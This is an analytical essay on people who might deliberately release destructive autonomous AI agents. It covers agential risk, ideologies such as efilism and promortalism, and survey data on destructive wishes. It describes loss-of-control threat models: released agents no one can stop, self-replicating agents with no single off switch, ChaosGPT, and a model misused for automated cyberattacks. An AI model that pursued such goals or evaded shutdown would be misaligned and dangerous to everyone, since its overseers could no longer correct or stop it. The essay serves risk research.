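# Omnicidal and misanthropic actors as potential releasers of destructive AI agents

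## What is an omnicidal actor, and what would it mean to release a destructive AI agent?

Omnicide is the killing of all, or almost all, human beings. An omnicidal actor is a person or group that wants omnicide and would act to bring it about. Few killers fit this description, because most murderers want particular people dead and most terrorists want something from the survivors. A misanthropic actor hates humanity in general and wants mass harm, though not necessarily extinction. Apocalyptic groups expect the world to end or be violently renewed, and some try to hasten it.

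Scholars have studied omnicidal actors less than the weapons they might use. The field of existential risk, which deals with events that would wipe humanity out or permanently ruin its prospects, emerged in the 1990s and 2000s and focused mostly on technologies such as nuclear weapons and genetic engineering. Writers in the field mentioned "psychopaths" or "terrorists" only in passing. In 2016 the philosopher Émile Torres proposed a separate study of agential risk, the danger posed by the people who might use a destructive technology, as distinct from the technology itself. AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps by themselves, are a recent addition to these technologies. Someone who wanted everyone dead might, in principle, start one and leave it to run.

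### Agents and tools

No technology destroys the world unless someone uses it, on purpose or by mistake. In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) called this pairing of user and technology the "agent-tool coupling". For example, an engineered pandemic requires someone to engineer the pathogen, and a missile launch requires someone to launch the missile. "Agent" has a broader meaning here than in computing and covers anything, human or not, that can choose its own actions.

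Later that year, Torres (2016) made the point for general readers in *Who would destroy the world?* using two imaginary worlds. In World A, almost everyone has access to many kinds of weapons that could destroy the world. In World B, a quarter of the population has access to one such weapon. World B seems the safer place to live if we consider only the weapons, but World A becomes the better choice once Torres adds that its citizens are pacifists and World B's are psychopaths.

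No real population is as uniform as the two in this example. Humanity looks more like world A with a few residents of world B living in it, so the average temperament matters much less than the number of dangerous people who can reach a weapon. A calculation in the same article shows that a small number can be enough. Suppose 500 people out of ten billion have access to a button that destroys everything, and each has a 1 percent chance of pressing it by accident in any decade. If their chances are independent, the probability that nobody presses it is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 percent, so destruction within the decade is more than 99 percent likely. Torres was writing about accidents, but the result is the same if the 1 percent is each person's chance of pressing the button out of malice.

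Torres distinguishes "error" from "terror" by what the person intended, since the damage may be identical, and thought that far more people could end the world by accident than would do it deliberately. The two can be hard to separate. A doomsday cult might accidentally let a pathogen escape before its planned release. A state trying to win a nuclear war might misjudge how many missiles it can fire without causing a nuclear winter that kills everyone, including its own citizens.

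### The doomsday button

To separate desire from ability, Torres imagined a future in which everyone on Earth has a doomsday button within reach, and considered who would press it on purpose. Pressing the button requires no money, skill, secrecy or patience, so the answer depends only on whether a person wants the outcome.

Someone who deliberately causes human extinction must want everyone else to die and accept dying too. The second condition rules out most violent organisations. North Korea's government and al-Qaeda want to rule or change humanity, and the Irish Republican Army's goal of reclaiming Northern Ireland required people to survive. Even suicide bombers generally die for a group that they expect to outlive them. Torres reserved the term "true omnicide" for suicide combined with killing everyone else, and in 2016 knew of no notable group that had embraced both.

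An omnicidal actor does not always have to be willing to die. The definition includes killing "almost all" people, so a sect that expects its own members to survive is omnicidal without any wish to die. Only someone who wants literal extinction has to be willing to die too. Torres also considered a button that sterilises everybody, which would end the species within a lifetime and let the person who pressed it die of old age, but this falls outside the definition because omnicide means killing.

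Nobody can run this test, which is an obvious weakness. Torres judged that the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 would plausibly have pressed the button. That may be right, but both are dead, so it is a guess. Pressing a button also takes only a second, whereas any real attempt to kill everyone would take long enough for a person to lose heart, quarrel with accomplices or attract the police. Presumably more people would press the button than would see such a project through, perhaps many more.

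### Four different aims

Not everyone who wants to "destroy the world" wants the same thing. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, separated four goals:

- killing a large part of the human population
- destroying civilisation
- triggering global violence or an apocalyptic war
- causing human extinction

Many dangerous actors have only one of these four goals as their ultimate aim, though the goals can overlap. Torres treats the goals as largely independent of motive, so religious belief, ecological despair or a private grudge could in principle lead to any of them. Only the last requires the actor's own death; someone who wants civilisation to fall, for example, may hope to survive and live in the forest.

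An actor's aim affects which weapon makes sense. In the 2016 article for general readers, Torres reasoned that a person who wants to abolish all suffering should prefer a weapon that kills everyone, because one that leaves billions of injured survivors would make things worse by that person's own standard. Ted Kaczynski, the American anti-technology bomber, wanted industrial society to collapse but did not want humanity to go extinct, so a weapon whose effects could not be limited would have defeated his purpose.

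### What it means to release an AI agent

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software lets it use tools such as a web browser or a programming environment and feeds the results back to it, so it can choose its next step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, adapt over many steps with uncertain outcomes and act on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight". Its examples include creating files and delegating work to other agents. From here on, "autonomous AI agent" means an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each one.

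Companies have less control over a model that runs on someone else's computer. They keep many of the strongest models on their own servers, where they can watch for abuse and close accounts. They also train models to refuse harmful requests. But anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. No company can cut off someone who runs such a model at home, and Casper and colleagues describe its safeguards as relatively easy to remove. They estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability.

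Here, releasing an AI agent means starting it and deliberately giving up the ability to direct or stop it. AI developers use "release" differently, to mean publishing a model. The nearest established idea is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. Most of that discussion concerns systems that escape against their makers' wishes, but the report allows that somebody might design or instruct a system to undermine human control, whether from malice or from a belief that humans should control AI less. It describes significant uncertainty about how common such motives are and whether people who have them could direct future systems to that end.

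Releasing an agent does not by itself cause loss of control in this full sense, because a hosting company may still be able to shut the agent down even after the releaser has given up control. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) warns, however, that an agent that leaves its original machines and copies itself has no single off switch.

### Adviser, tool and released agent

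Discussions of AI and mass murder often fail to distinguish uses of AI that differ in who does the work and who can still change course. When the AI is an adviser, it answers questions and a human attacker does everything else. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) warns that AI assistants in this role could give non-experts the knowledge to make biological weapons. The attacker still needs materials, a place to work and the will to carry out the attack.

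A directed tool carries out some of the attack itself, while a person chooses the target and can call off the attack. Casper and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic that attackers misused its model in 2025 to carry out a largely automated set of cyberattacks. Software that does nearly all the work is still a directed tool, not a released agent, if its operator can redirect it later.

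A person who releases an agent sets a goal for it (or sets none) and then gives up control. ChaosGPT, a 2023 project that gave an agent the goal of destroying humanity, was an early, feeble step toward this. Release is not sharply distinct from directed use, since an operator might keep the password and never log in again. It seems reasonable to count an agent as released if the person who started it can no longer stop it.

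Released agents don't fit neatly into the usual categories of AI harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) divides harm done by agents according to whether the operator was benign or malicious, which puts release on the malicious side. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) profiles AI systems outside human control and excludes those that human attackers direct. A malicious person releases the agent, but nobody controls it afterwards, so research on either malicious use or uncontrolled AI can easily overlook this case. Evidence about one use of AI is also a poor guide to another. For example, a would-be killer who questions a chatbot has shown an interest in advice, but not a willingness to let a machine do the killing.

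### How the idea entered the AI literature

Early writing on dangerous AI dealt mainly with accidents. Roman Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) tried to list every way AI could become dangerous, and considered a spontaneous machine rebellion, as in films, probably the least likely. *The AI risk repository* (2024) explains that the scheme sorts these routes by timing (before or after deployment) and by cause (on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or independently, from within the AI itself). Releasing a destructive agent would usually fall under "after deployment, on purpose". So would using a chatbot to write fake political news, which suggests that the category is broad.

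*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), which builds on that taxonomy, ranks AI made malevolent on purpose as the most dangerous type and the hardest to defend against. The reasoning is that a malicious designer's system can have all the faults of a careless designer's, plus the intent to harm.

In *Unethical Research* (2016), Pistono and Yampolskiy considered how someone might deliberately create a malevolent AI. They observed that researchers had published hundreds of proposals for safe machines but, to their knowledge, nothing on this question. Their list of eleven possible culprits includes armies, corporations and unscrupulous AI safety researchers seeking funding. Doomsday cults are the only group on the list defined by a wish to end the world, though it also includes depressed people seeking "suicide by AI" and psychopaths who want a place in the history books. Pistono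 and Yampolskiy wrote that the important thing was how many such people and attempts there would be, but they gave no estimate.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, gave a fuller argument in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (May 2023). He defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. Once a recipe for such a system exists, he argued, the fastest way for one to appear is for someone with the skills and means to build it in order to destroy humanity or part of it. Hatred, delusion and psychosis already drive people to violence, but the damage is limited because such states are somewhat rare and individuals generally lack the means to harm everyone. A public recipe would provide those means, and then one or a few people would be enough. A nuclear bomb, by contrast, takes huge capital and expertise and destroys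 one city or region. Bengio also foresaw that the person might not need to build much, because any hacker could write new instructions for a downloadable model. He acknowledged that AI in 2023 was not powerful enough for this scenario.

The argument is sound, but it establishes only that a rogue AI could be built, which Bengio distinguished from the claim that one will be. The likelihood of someone building one depends on how many people have both the desire and the skill, and on whether they could get access to a system powerful enough to carry out their aim.

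Hendrycks and colleagues also discussed this in 2023, in a section called "Unleashing AI Agents". They noted that developers increasingly build AIs that act in the world by themselves, unlike a hammer, which a person has to use. A person can therefore now build something that pursues a dangerous goal. They added that releasing a sufficiently powerful agent could cause mass destruction even if nobody told it to do harm. Possible releasers therefore include many people who are not omnicidal, such as those who think AI should succeed humanity or that AIs deserve freedom. The only figure they gave for the malicious group was an estimate that sociopaths and psychopaths make up about 3 percent of the population, which is less useful because hardly any of those people want humanity dead.

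*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) gives the most explicit treatment. It sorts imaginable AI-driven omnicides into five categories. Unintentional cases form one, and intentional cases form the other four, according to whether the intent to kill belonged to states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself. A case counts as intentional even if the attacker meant to kill only some people and ended up killing nearly everyone, on the model of the legal doctrine of transferred intent. Torres would call the same event an error if extinction was never the goal. If an individual released an agent in order to kill everyone, the case would fall under individuals, even if the AI did all the killing.

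Critch and Tsimerman illustrate the individuals branch with a story in which AI companies develop simulators of the real world for planning and sell cheap access to the public. Some customers use them to rehearse crimes, and online leaderboards rank the most shocking simulated atrocities. People begin to talk about wiping out humanity, at first as a joke, and more of them come to genuinely want it. Groups of omnicidal people then train themselves and their AI systems in the simulations until they have fixed the flaws in their plan. They carry it out in the real world, and most or all humans die in the attacks and the conflicts that follow.

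Critch and Tsimerman offer the story to illustrate a possibility, in reply to sceptics who ask how AI could lead to extinction. They attach no probability to it, and it should carry no weight as evidence. The paper offers no support for the step from simulated cruelty to a real wish for omnicide. Its one historical example of a group calling for extinction is the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which, as Torres noted in 2016, rejects violence and coercion. The AI systems in the story train alongside human plotters who decide when to strike, which makes them closer to directed tools than to released agents.

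## Why would anyone want everyone dead?

Some people who argue for human extinction do so out of compassion. In 2016 Torres listed five kinds of agent that might deliberately cause an existential catastrophe: superintelligent machines, rogue states, religious terrorists, ecoterrorists and "idiosyncratic actors" with private motives such as revenge. Later that year Torres added negative utilitarians, who believe the aim of morality is to minimise suffering. Machines are not people, and states generally try to survive, so four human motives remain: ending suffering, saving nature, purifying the world for religious reasons, and personal grievance.

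The list covers more than omnicide, because an existential catastrophe can also leave humanity alive but with its prospects ruined. Some of the people on the list don't want anyone to die. Almost everyone who holds the views behind these motives is peaceful, and most of the views don't lead to killing everyone.

### Ending suffering

Strict negative utilitarianism holds that an act is right if no alternative would leave less suffering. Happiness counts only if it reduces suffering. Karl Popper proposed something close to this in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, as a clearer guide for politics than trying to make people happy.

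In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), the philosopher R. N. Smart objected to the theory with a thought experiment. A ruler controls a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Without it, everyone now alive would still die eventually, and would certainly suffer somewhat first. Using the weapon would reduce suffering, so a negative utilitarian has to call it the ruler's duty. Smart thought that such a "benevolent world-exploder" would obviously be wicked, and concluded that the theory was wrong.

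Popper also endorsed principles against tyranny and intolerance, which might rule out destroying the world, since doing so without asking anyone is arguably tyrannical. Smart replied that the main reason to oppose a well-meaning tyranny is the misery it causes in the long run, which would not occur if everyone were dead.

Philosophers have repeated Smart's objection for decades, usually to recommend another form of utilitarianism. Knutsson (2019) replies in *The world destruction argument* that the other forms have the same problem. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose humanity's future would contain 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. Someone could instead kill everyone painlessly and replace them with new beings, whose future would contain 200 units of happiness and 30 of suffering. A traditional utilitarian subtracts suffering from happiness, gets 90 for the first future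 and 170 for the second, and has to approve of the killing. A negative utilitarian compares only the suffering, 10 against 30, and has to oppose it. But if the killer could leave the world empty, with no suffering, the negative utilitarian would have to prefer that to both futures.

Knutsson adds that killing to prevent something worse, as when a vet puts down an animal in agony, is one of the less objectionable kinds of killing, and that killing to create extra happiness is harder to defend. This is a good answer to a traditional utilitarian but a weak one to anyone else, who can reject both theories if they find both results abhorrent.

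Knutsson gives several reasons to doubt that killing everyone would ever be the best option in practice, even for a negative utilitarian. If only humans died, there would be room for more wild animals to suffer, and no people left to help them. If all sentient life on Earth died, it might evolve again. People who want to reduce suffering also have strong reasons to compromise with others, who overwhelmingly want to live. On the other side, extinction would stop humanity from spreading into space and multiplying suffering there. Knutsson doesn't try to settle which considerations weigh more. Smart's example avoids this uncertainty by stipulating that the ruler's weapon works and that suffering ends, which no real person could know.

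Many philosophers who worry about suffering avoid the conclusion. Weaker versions of negative utilitarianism give happiness some weight. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) bases value on needs instead of pleasure and pain in order to escape a duty to end all sentient life. Other philosophers accept that extinction might be good but would bring it about without killing. Handfield's *A good exit* argues that our descendants' lives may eventually become so wretched that, considered impartially, it would be better for the species to end. Some future generation would then make the sacrifice of ensuring that it has no descendants.

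### Antinatalism, promortalism and efilism

Antinatalism is the view that it is wrong to bring new sentient beings into existence. Its best-known defender is the South African philosopher David Benatar, who wrote *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). Part of his argument rests on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. If a person never exists, it is good that they avoid pain, but it is not bad that they miss out on pleasure, because there is nobody to miss it. On this view, having a child exposes someone to harm that could have been avoided without depriving anyone.

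If everybody accepted Benatar's antinatalist argument that having children is wrong, humanity would die out within about a lifetime without anyone being killed. Benatar gives two reasons why the argument doesn't justify killing. Death is itself one of the serious harms that come with existing, so nobody who has been born can stop existing without being harmed. Killing people also violates their right to decide for themselves whether going on living is worse than dying. Benatar doesn't want to ban having children either, because he thinks the law should allow people to do some things that are wrong. He restated these views in 2025, after Guy Edward Bartkus, who died bombing a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, had cited antinatalism in a manifesto. Benatar complained that the press had concentrated on antinatalism when Bartkus had also called himself a promortalist, a label with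 a much clearer connection to killing.

Promortalism is the view that it is better for sentient beings to die sooner rather than later. Some philosophers think Benatar's asymmetry leads to promortalism. They ask why missing out on pleasure is bad for someone who has stopped existing if it is not bad for someone who never existed. Benatar answers that death deprives people of good things they would have had, and that it annihilates them, which is bad in itself. Leak (2026) examines both answers in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?* and describes the question as unresolved.

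Even if promortalists are right that death would benefit every person alive, it doesn't follow that anyone may kill. Someone can hold that view and still think that each person has to make the choice. Writers disagree about whether promortalists accept this limit, and the word seems to cover both those who do and those who don't. *Murder of the Universe?* (Pozzoli, 2025) describes promortalism as permitting or even promoting suicide but opposing harm to others. *Killing for Nothing* (Baumgartner, 2025) defines it as preferring an earlier death "whether voluntarily or involuntarily". According to The Intercept (2025), the manifesto attributed to Bartkus says that promortalists want death to come "sooner rather than later" and preferably peacefully, which is compatible with either definition.

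Efilism, from "life" spelled backwards, is the view that all sentient life should end because life contains suffering. It began online in the late 2000s, and most of its adherents follow a small number of influencers. Efilists like to ask whether you would press a "big red button" that wiped out all life. Smart invented his painless world-exploder to discredit a theory, whereas efilists think that pressing the button is right. Torres's June 2025 Truthdig article, *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, quotes a leading efilist who would accept even an agonising death for every living thing if nothing else would end suffering for good.

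Benatar would presumably think pressing the button is wrong for the same reason any other killing is, which is that it overrides the wishes of everyone who would rather live. Efilists who would press it must either deny that consent matters or think that ending suffering matters more. Efilism therefore comes closer than any other doctrine to requiring omnicide.

Pressing an imaginary button is very different from attacking someone. Pozzoli notes that not all efilists see themselves as violent. The main efilist forum on Reddit had rules against violent speech, though its moderators may have wanted partly to avoid trouble with the site. But several prominent influencers have justified violence or openly called for it. An ordinary attack is hard to defend by efilists' own standard, because it hurts people and leaves almost all of the world's suffering in place.

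### Saving nature

Some environmentalists believe that the Earth would be better off without people. Torres explains how this belief could turn into a case for killing. The world's wild vertebrate populations fell by 52 percent between 1970 and 2010, and a mass extinction appears to be starting. Humans are responsible, and someone could argue that they should be exterminated, just as people would exterminate a species of cockroach that did the same damage.

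In the analogy, people would exterminate the cockroaches because they think a cockroach's life hardly matters. But radical environmentalism, as Torres describes it, is founded on biocentrism, the belief that humans have no more intrinsic value than any other creature. A consistent biocentrist might well hesitate to exterminate even the cockroaches. To get from biocentrism to omnicide, someone must also believe it is acceptable to kill every member of a species for the good of other species.

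The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement (VHEMT), the best-known group in favour of human extinction, asks people to stop having children so that the biosphere can recover. The student newspaper Daily Nexus reported that VHEMT had ruled out mass murder and thought suicide "a hard sell". In its first newsletter, *These EXIT Times* (1991), the movement looked forward to a world in which the remaining creatures would be free to live, die and evolve. Its founder, Les Knight, has dismissed efilism as human hubris because efilists would destroy the animals he wants to save.

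The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement (VHEMT) wants people to choose extinction, and a weapon would take away that choice. Discussions of extinction risk sometimes miss this. *The map of agents which may create x-risks*, a forum post that extends Torres's categories, lists VHEMT with the Islamic State among agents willing to end the world but lacking the technology.

The Gaia Liberation Front, a much more obscure group from the 1990s, supported voluntary efforts but considered them too slow, because people would go on damaging the planet for decades even if all births stopped at once. It therefore also favoured involuntary sterilisation, and would have welcomed the escape of a virus that killed humans. This position is omnicidal if the group meant it, but it may not have. In *Re*, a mailing-list message about the Front and VHEMT, Cline-James (1998) quoted a correspondent who thought that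 both seemed serious but read more like black humour.

In September 2010, James Lee took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building near Washington, armed with a gun and explosives. Police snipers shot him dead after hours of negotiation. Lee demanded programmes about how to "reverse human civilization" and wanted people to stop having babies, whom he described as future pollution. Torres thinks Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilised everyone. That seems right, but being prepared to kill for these demands is different from wanting everyone killed.

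Most radical environmentalists who break the law attack property. The Earth Liberation Front, whose members the FBI treated as a serious domestic terror threat, told its anonymous supporters to inflict economic damage on companies that harm the environment and to follow strict nonviolence guidelines.

### Religious purification

Many people believe the world will end soon. Torres cites a 2010 survey by the Pew Research Center in which 41 percent of Americans thought Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. In a 2012 survey, 83 percent of people in Afghanistan and 68 percent in Turkey expected to live to see the Mahdi, the redeemer who appears at the end of days in Islamic tradition. Such beliefs do not usually lead to violence, since tens of millions of Americans hold them and few are dangerous.

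Most apocalyptic belief is passive. Believers expect God to end the world when God chooses, and they only have to wait and be ready. Belief becomes active when a group decides that it has a part to play. Torres, drawing on the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, argues that this is more likely when something threatens a group's basic identity, its members cannot bear to lose, and they see no ordinary human way to win. People in that position may come to see their troubles as part of a cosmic war, in which almost any cruelty can seem justified and there is no public whose support they might lose by going too far.

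Violent apocalyptic groups usually expect some people to survive. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo taught that its own members and others with good karma would live through Armageddon. The Islamic State expected a Muslim army to win a great battle in Syria and then conquer Constantinople. Followers of Christian Identity, an American movement, believe they must purify the world through violence before Jesus returns, which would make little sense if nobody were left to live in it.

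Torres counted the Islamic State among movements that have advocated something like omnicide. This is hard to reconcile with Torres's more convincing argument, in the article from later in 2016, that weapons of total destruction would spoil the group's plans for Muslim control of the Middle East.

Other apocalyptic groups have turned to suicide. In 1997, 39 members of Heaven's Gate, an American sect, killed themselves, believing they would board a spacecraft travelling behind a comet. They thought the Earth was about to be "recycled", but they left everyone else alone. In Uganda, the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God killed 778 people after a prophecy failed and its members grew restless. Torres classifies this case as mass suicide, although the article uses the word "slaughtered".

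### Grievance against humanity

Torres's "idiosyncratic actors" need no doctrine. The main example is Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999. They had hoped to match the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, but their largest bombs failed to explode in a cafeteria with 488 students inside. Torres believes the pair wanted revenge on school bullies.

The guess that they would have pressed the doomsday button therefore depends on their extending that hatred from their classmates to the whole world, which Torres assumes but does not show. Revenge also fits badly with extinction, because someone who wants to show others "who's boss" needs some of them to be alive afterwards. Bartkus also wanted an audience, despite his efilist beliefs. Pozzoli recounts that he tried to livestream his attack and said it was meant "to get people's attention".

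Marvin Heemeyer, another of Torres's examples, was even further from wanting everyone dead. After a long zoning dispute with his town in Colorado, he armoured a bulldozer and, in 2004, knocked down one building after another. He was the only person who died, and sympathetic residents thought he had tried not to hurt anyone. Heemeyer's grudge was against one town, and he chose targets there, whereas Torres asks what such a man might do with a grudge against civilisation and a powerful enough weapon.

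Some killers seem to have hated life in general. Bartkus listed among his sources transcripts of videos that the gunman in the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting allegedly recorded. If they are genuine, the gunman disagreed with efilists on several points but supported them because he hated "life and value". Efilists say they want to end life out of concern for those who suffer. The speaker in the videos reached much the same conclusion from hatred, so we can infer little about a person's motive from the conclusion alone. Despair may also matter as much as doctrine. The Intercept reported that Bartkus wrote about his own mental health problems. *No Lives Matter*, an online network that celebrates mass shooters, offers hardly any argument for its hatred of humanity.

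### Has anyone combined suicide with omnicide?

Torres's 2016 claim that no notable group had embraced both suicide and omnicide was already doubtful as a claim about ideas. Efilists had been discussing universal extinction online for several years, and the Gaia Liberation Front had endorsed involuntary human extinction in the 1990s, perhaps as a joke. The French animal rights activist Marie Huot had gone further much earlier, saying in 1892 that she would blow up the whole universe, and herself with it, if she ever had the means.

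Torres's 2025 article partly revises the claim. It describes efilists as explicit supporters of extinction who would press the button "without hesitation", which would kill them too. But Truthdig puts their number at perhaps a few hundred, and they are an online audience without the leadership, money or discipline of a sect like Aum. Bartkus both hoped the planet would be sterilised of life and died in his own attack, but he had no means of achieving that goal, and his bomb killed nobody else.

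Promortalist and efilist writing changes this assessment slightly. There is now a doctrine that calls for everyone's death, including the believer's own, and at least one man has died in an attack on its behalf. No notable organisation is known to have adopted the doctrine as a plan. Torres's original claim is still correct if it refers to organised groups that have tried to kill everyone.

### Why the motive affects the choice of weapon

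Anyone who wants something to survive has a reason to avoid a weapon that nobody can limit or stop, because it would probably destroy that too. An environmentalist who wanted humans gone would need a weapon that spared other species. A sect with chosen survivors would need a way to protect them, unless it trusted God to do so. A person with a grievance usually has particular targets in mind and wants other people to be alive to hear about the attack.

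Efilists have the opposite problem, because a weapon that left any survivors, even animals, would defeat their purpose. They also couldn't accept conscious machines replacing us, since the machines might suffer too. In Truthdig, Torres contrasts this position with the view of some people in Silicon Valley that human extinction would be fine or even desirable as long as superior AIs replaced us.

People who want to end all suffering have a specific reason to be wary of AI. Knutsson considers AI one of the most feasible ways to cause human extinction, but also the one most likely to fill space with new sentient beings. An AI with human-level abilities or better might expand beyond Earth to gather resources for its goals and create such beings along the way, which could lead to vastly more suffering than there is now. Knutsson therefore suggests that killing everyone with AI will not become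 the best option for a negative utilitarian, though he allows that someone might one day be confident enough about an AI's values to think otherwise. A person who released an agent and gave up control of it would have to be very confident about its values. This reasoning will only deter people who think their position through, and someone in despair may not.

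## How many people want this, and how many act on it?

Nobody knows how many people want humanity dead. Researchers have asked tens of thousands of people about related wishes, such as wanting society to burn, and a sizeable minority agree with even the extreme statements. Very few people have ever tried to act on such a wish. Perhaps hardly any of those who agree are sincere, or perhaps more of them are but have lacked the means to act. The second possibility is worrying because a new technology could supply those means.

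### The Need for Chaos

The best-known survey research on destructive wishes comes from political science. In *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023) tried to explain why some people spread hostile rumours about politicians of both main American parties. They suggested that people who crave status but feel shut out of it may prefer to wreck the social order rather than climb it slowly. They called this state of mind the Need for Chaos and expect it to vary with a person's circumstances.

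To measure it, the researchers tested 11 statements on 1,004 American adults and kept seven. People rate each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the total scores averaged only 0.17. The paper draws on eight American surveys from 2018 to 2022, with a total of 10,921 participants.

*Some people just want to watch the world burn* (Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues, 2021) put the same seven statements to 12,250 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. It identified four groups using latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people by their pattern of answers, without an arbitrary cut-off for a "high" score. The table paraphrases the statements and gives each group's average answer to each one, along with the group's share of respondents across the four countries.

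| Statement | Low Chaos | Rebuilders | Medium Chaos | High Chaos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters abroad give me a thrill | 1.15 | 2.06 | 3.54 | 6.05 |
| I fantasise about a disaster killing most people so that a few can start again | 1.30 | 3.48 | 3.70 | 6.09 |
| Society should burn to the ground | 1.20 | 3.90 | 3.69 | 6.11 |
| I think of our institutions and want them all to burn | 1.80 | 4.40 | 3.90 | 5.90 |
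| Our institutions are beyond repair and we must start over | 2.26 | 4.34 | 3.92 | 5.69 |
| I need chaos around me or I get bored | 1.43 | 2.49 | 3.69 | 5.99 |
| I sometimes feel like destroying beautiful things | 1.07 | 1.29 | 4.14 | 6.57 |
| Share of respondents | 60–70% | 8–13% | 15–21% | 3–10% |

Rebuilders lean towards tearing down institutions but have almost no interest in destroying beautiful things. Arceneaux and colleagues think these people want a better society and imagine getting it without violence. The answers are consistent with wanting a better society, but the claim about nonviolence is a guess, because none of the seven statements mentions violence by people.

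The High Chaos group agreed with every statement, and most strongly with the one about beautiful things. It made up 3 percent of respondents in Britain, 5 percent in the United States, 8 percent in Australia and 10 percent in Canada. Rebuilders and High Chaos together made up 15 to 19 percent in each country, but in Britain and the United States a large majority of these were Rebuilders.

Later polls have used some of the same statements. *A need for chaos powers some Americans' support for Elon Musk* (Young and Arceneaux, 2025) describes a University of Delaware survey of 1,600 Americans in February and March 2025. The survey included the statements about a disaster killing most of humanity, burning society to the ground, starting over with new institutions, and needing chaos. For each statement, fewer than 20 percent of respondents agreed strongly or somewhat.

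Exact figures exist for two of the statements. Verasight's *About seven in ten reject the idea that American society should be torn down* reports that in a poll of 1,000 Americans in the same weeks, 14 percent agreed that American society should burn to the ground, including 4 percent who agreed strongly. Verasight's *More reject than embrace the urge to let U.S. institutions 'all burn'* reports that 29 percent wanted to let all U.S. institutions burn, including 7 percent who agreed strongly. The McCourtney Institute for Democracy's *American institutions? 1 in 5 say "let them burn"* describes a Penn State poll from five months earlier that used nearly the same words and found about one in five in agreement. Differences in how the pollsters recruited people and set out the answers may explain the gap as much as any change in opinion.

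*Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* (Bertrams and Krispenz, November 2026) found much lower scores. Its 817 participants were recruited through a paid research website, so they don't represent any country's population. The average answer to the statement about a disaster killing most of humanity was 1.6 out of 7, and the median answer to all seven statements was 1, the lowest possible. People with higher scores were more likely to justify political violence (a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match). The correlation with misanthropy was weaker, at 0.29, so plenty of people report wanting chaos without much hatred of humanity, or the reverse.

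Only one of the seven statements concerns mass death. It describes a fantasy about a natural disaster, which the person would not have to cause, and it leaves a small group alive. In Petersen and colleagues' theory, the typical chaos-seeker wants status, which requires other people, so human extinction would not serve that goal. In the American sample of the four-country study, High Chaos respondents rated their willingness to join an illegal protest almost 3 points higher than Low Chaos respondents did, on a scale from 0 to 10. They were also more willing to work for a political party, a candidate or a campaign group, which someone who wanted everyone dead would have little reason to do.

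### Human extinction and the end of the world

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad. Of these, 143 (78 percent) said it would, and 40 chose "not bad". The sample was small, and because participants had only two options, "not bad" could reflect a wish for extinction, indifference, a belief that nature would recover, or the thought that nobody would be around to mind.

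The same researchers asked 257 people in Britain to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everybody. About 83 percent ranked them in that order, but only 66 percent of 99 Oxford students did. Some of the others may have misread the question or thought that surviving the catastrophe would be worse than dying, so a different ranking doesn't necessarily mean that someone wants extinction.

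Schubert and colleagues then asked those who gave the expected ranking which step down was bigger. Only 23 percent of the British group thought that going from 80 percent dead to everyone dead was worse than going from no deaths to 80 percent. Most people apparently object to the killing more than to the end of the species, which may be why someone can answer that extinction is "not bad" and still be horrified by anyone who tried to cause it.

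In five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, Coleman and colleagues found that people consider preventing human extinction a priority that deserves far more resources than it gets (*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*). The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent.

Many more people expect the world to end than want it to. The psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed 1,409 American adults from a wide range of religions. Nearly one in three believed the world would end in their lifetime. The researchers also asked who or what would cause the end, how much influence people felt they had over it, and whether it would be a good thing (Petrova, 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*). Evangelical Protestants and Muslims tended to see it more positively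 than other groups, as a necessary step towards something better. Billet told the German broadcaster DW that some people who talk about the end of the world mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or its transformation into a utopia.

Some peaceful believers think the end is near, welcome it and hope to hasten it by prayer or missionary work, so these beliefs alone don't show that someone is dangerous. Welcoming the end also wasn't associated with wanting to let disasters happen. Respondents who saw the end positively were more tolerant of global risks, but they also gave more support to extreme measures against those risks, which puzzled the researchers.

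### Why agreement overstates intent

Surveys are bad at measuring anything very rare. Suppose one person in a million truly wants to kill everyone, and one in a hundred says so as a joke or by mistake. A survey of a million people would get about 10,000 false omnicidal answers and one true one. A survey of ordinary size would probably miss the true one. A random sample of 12,250 people would have about a 1.2 percent chance of including even one such person.

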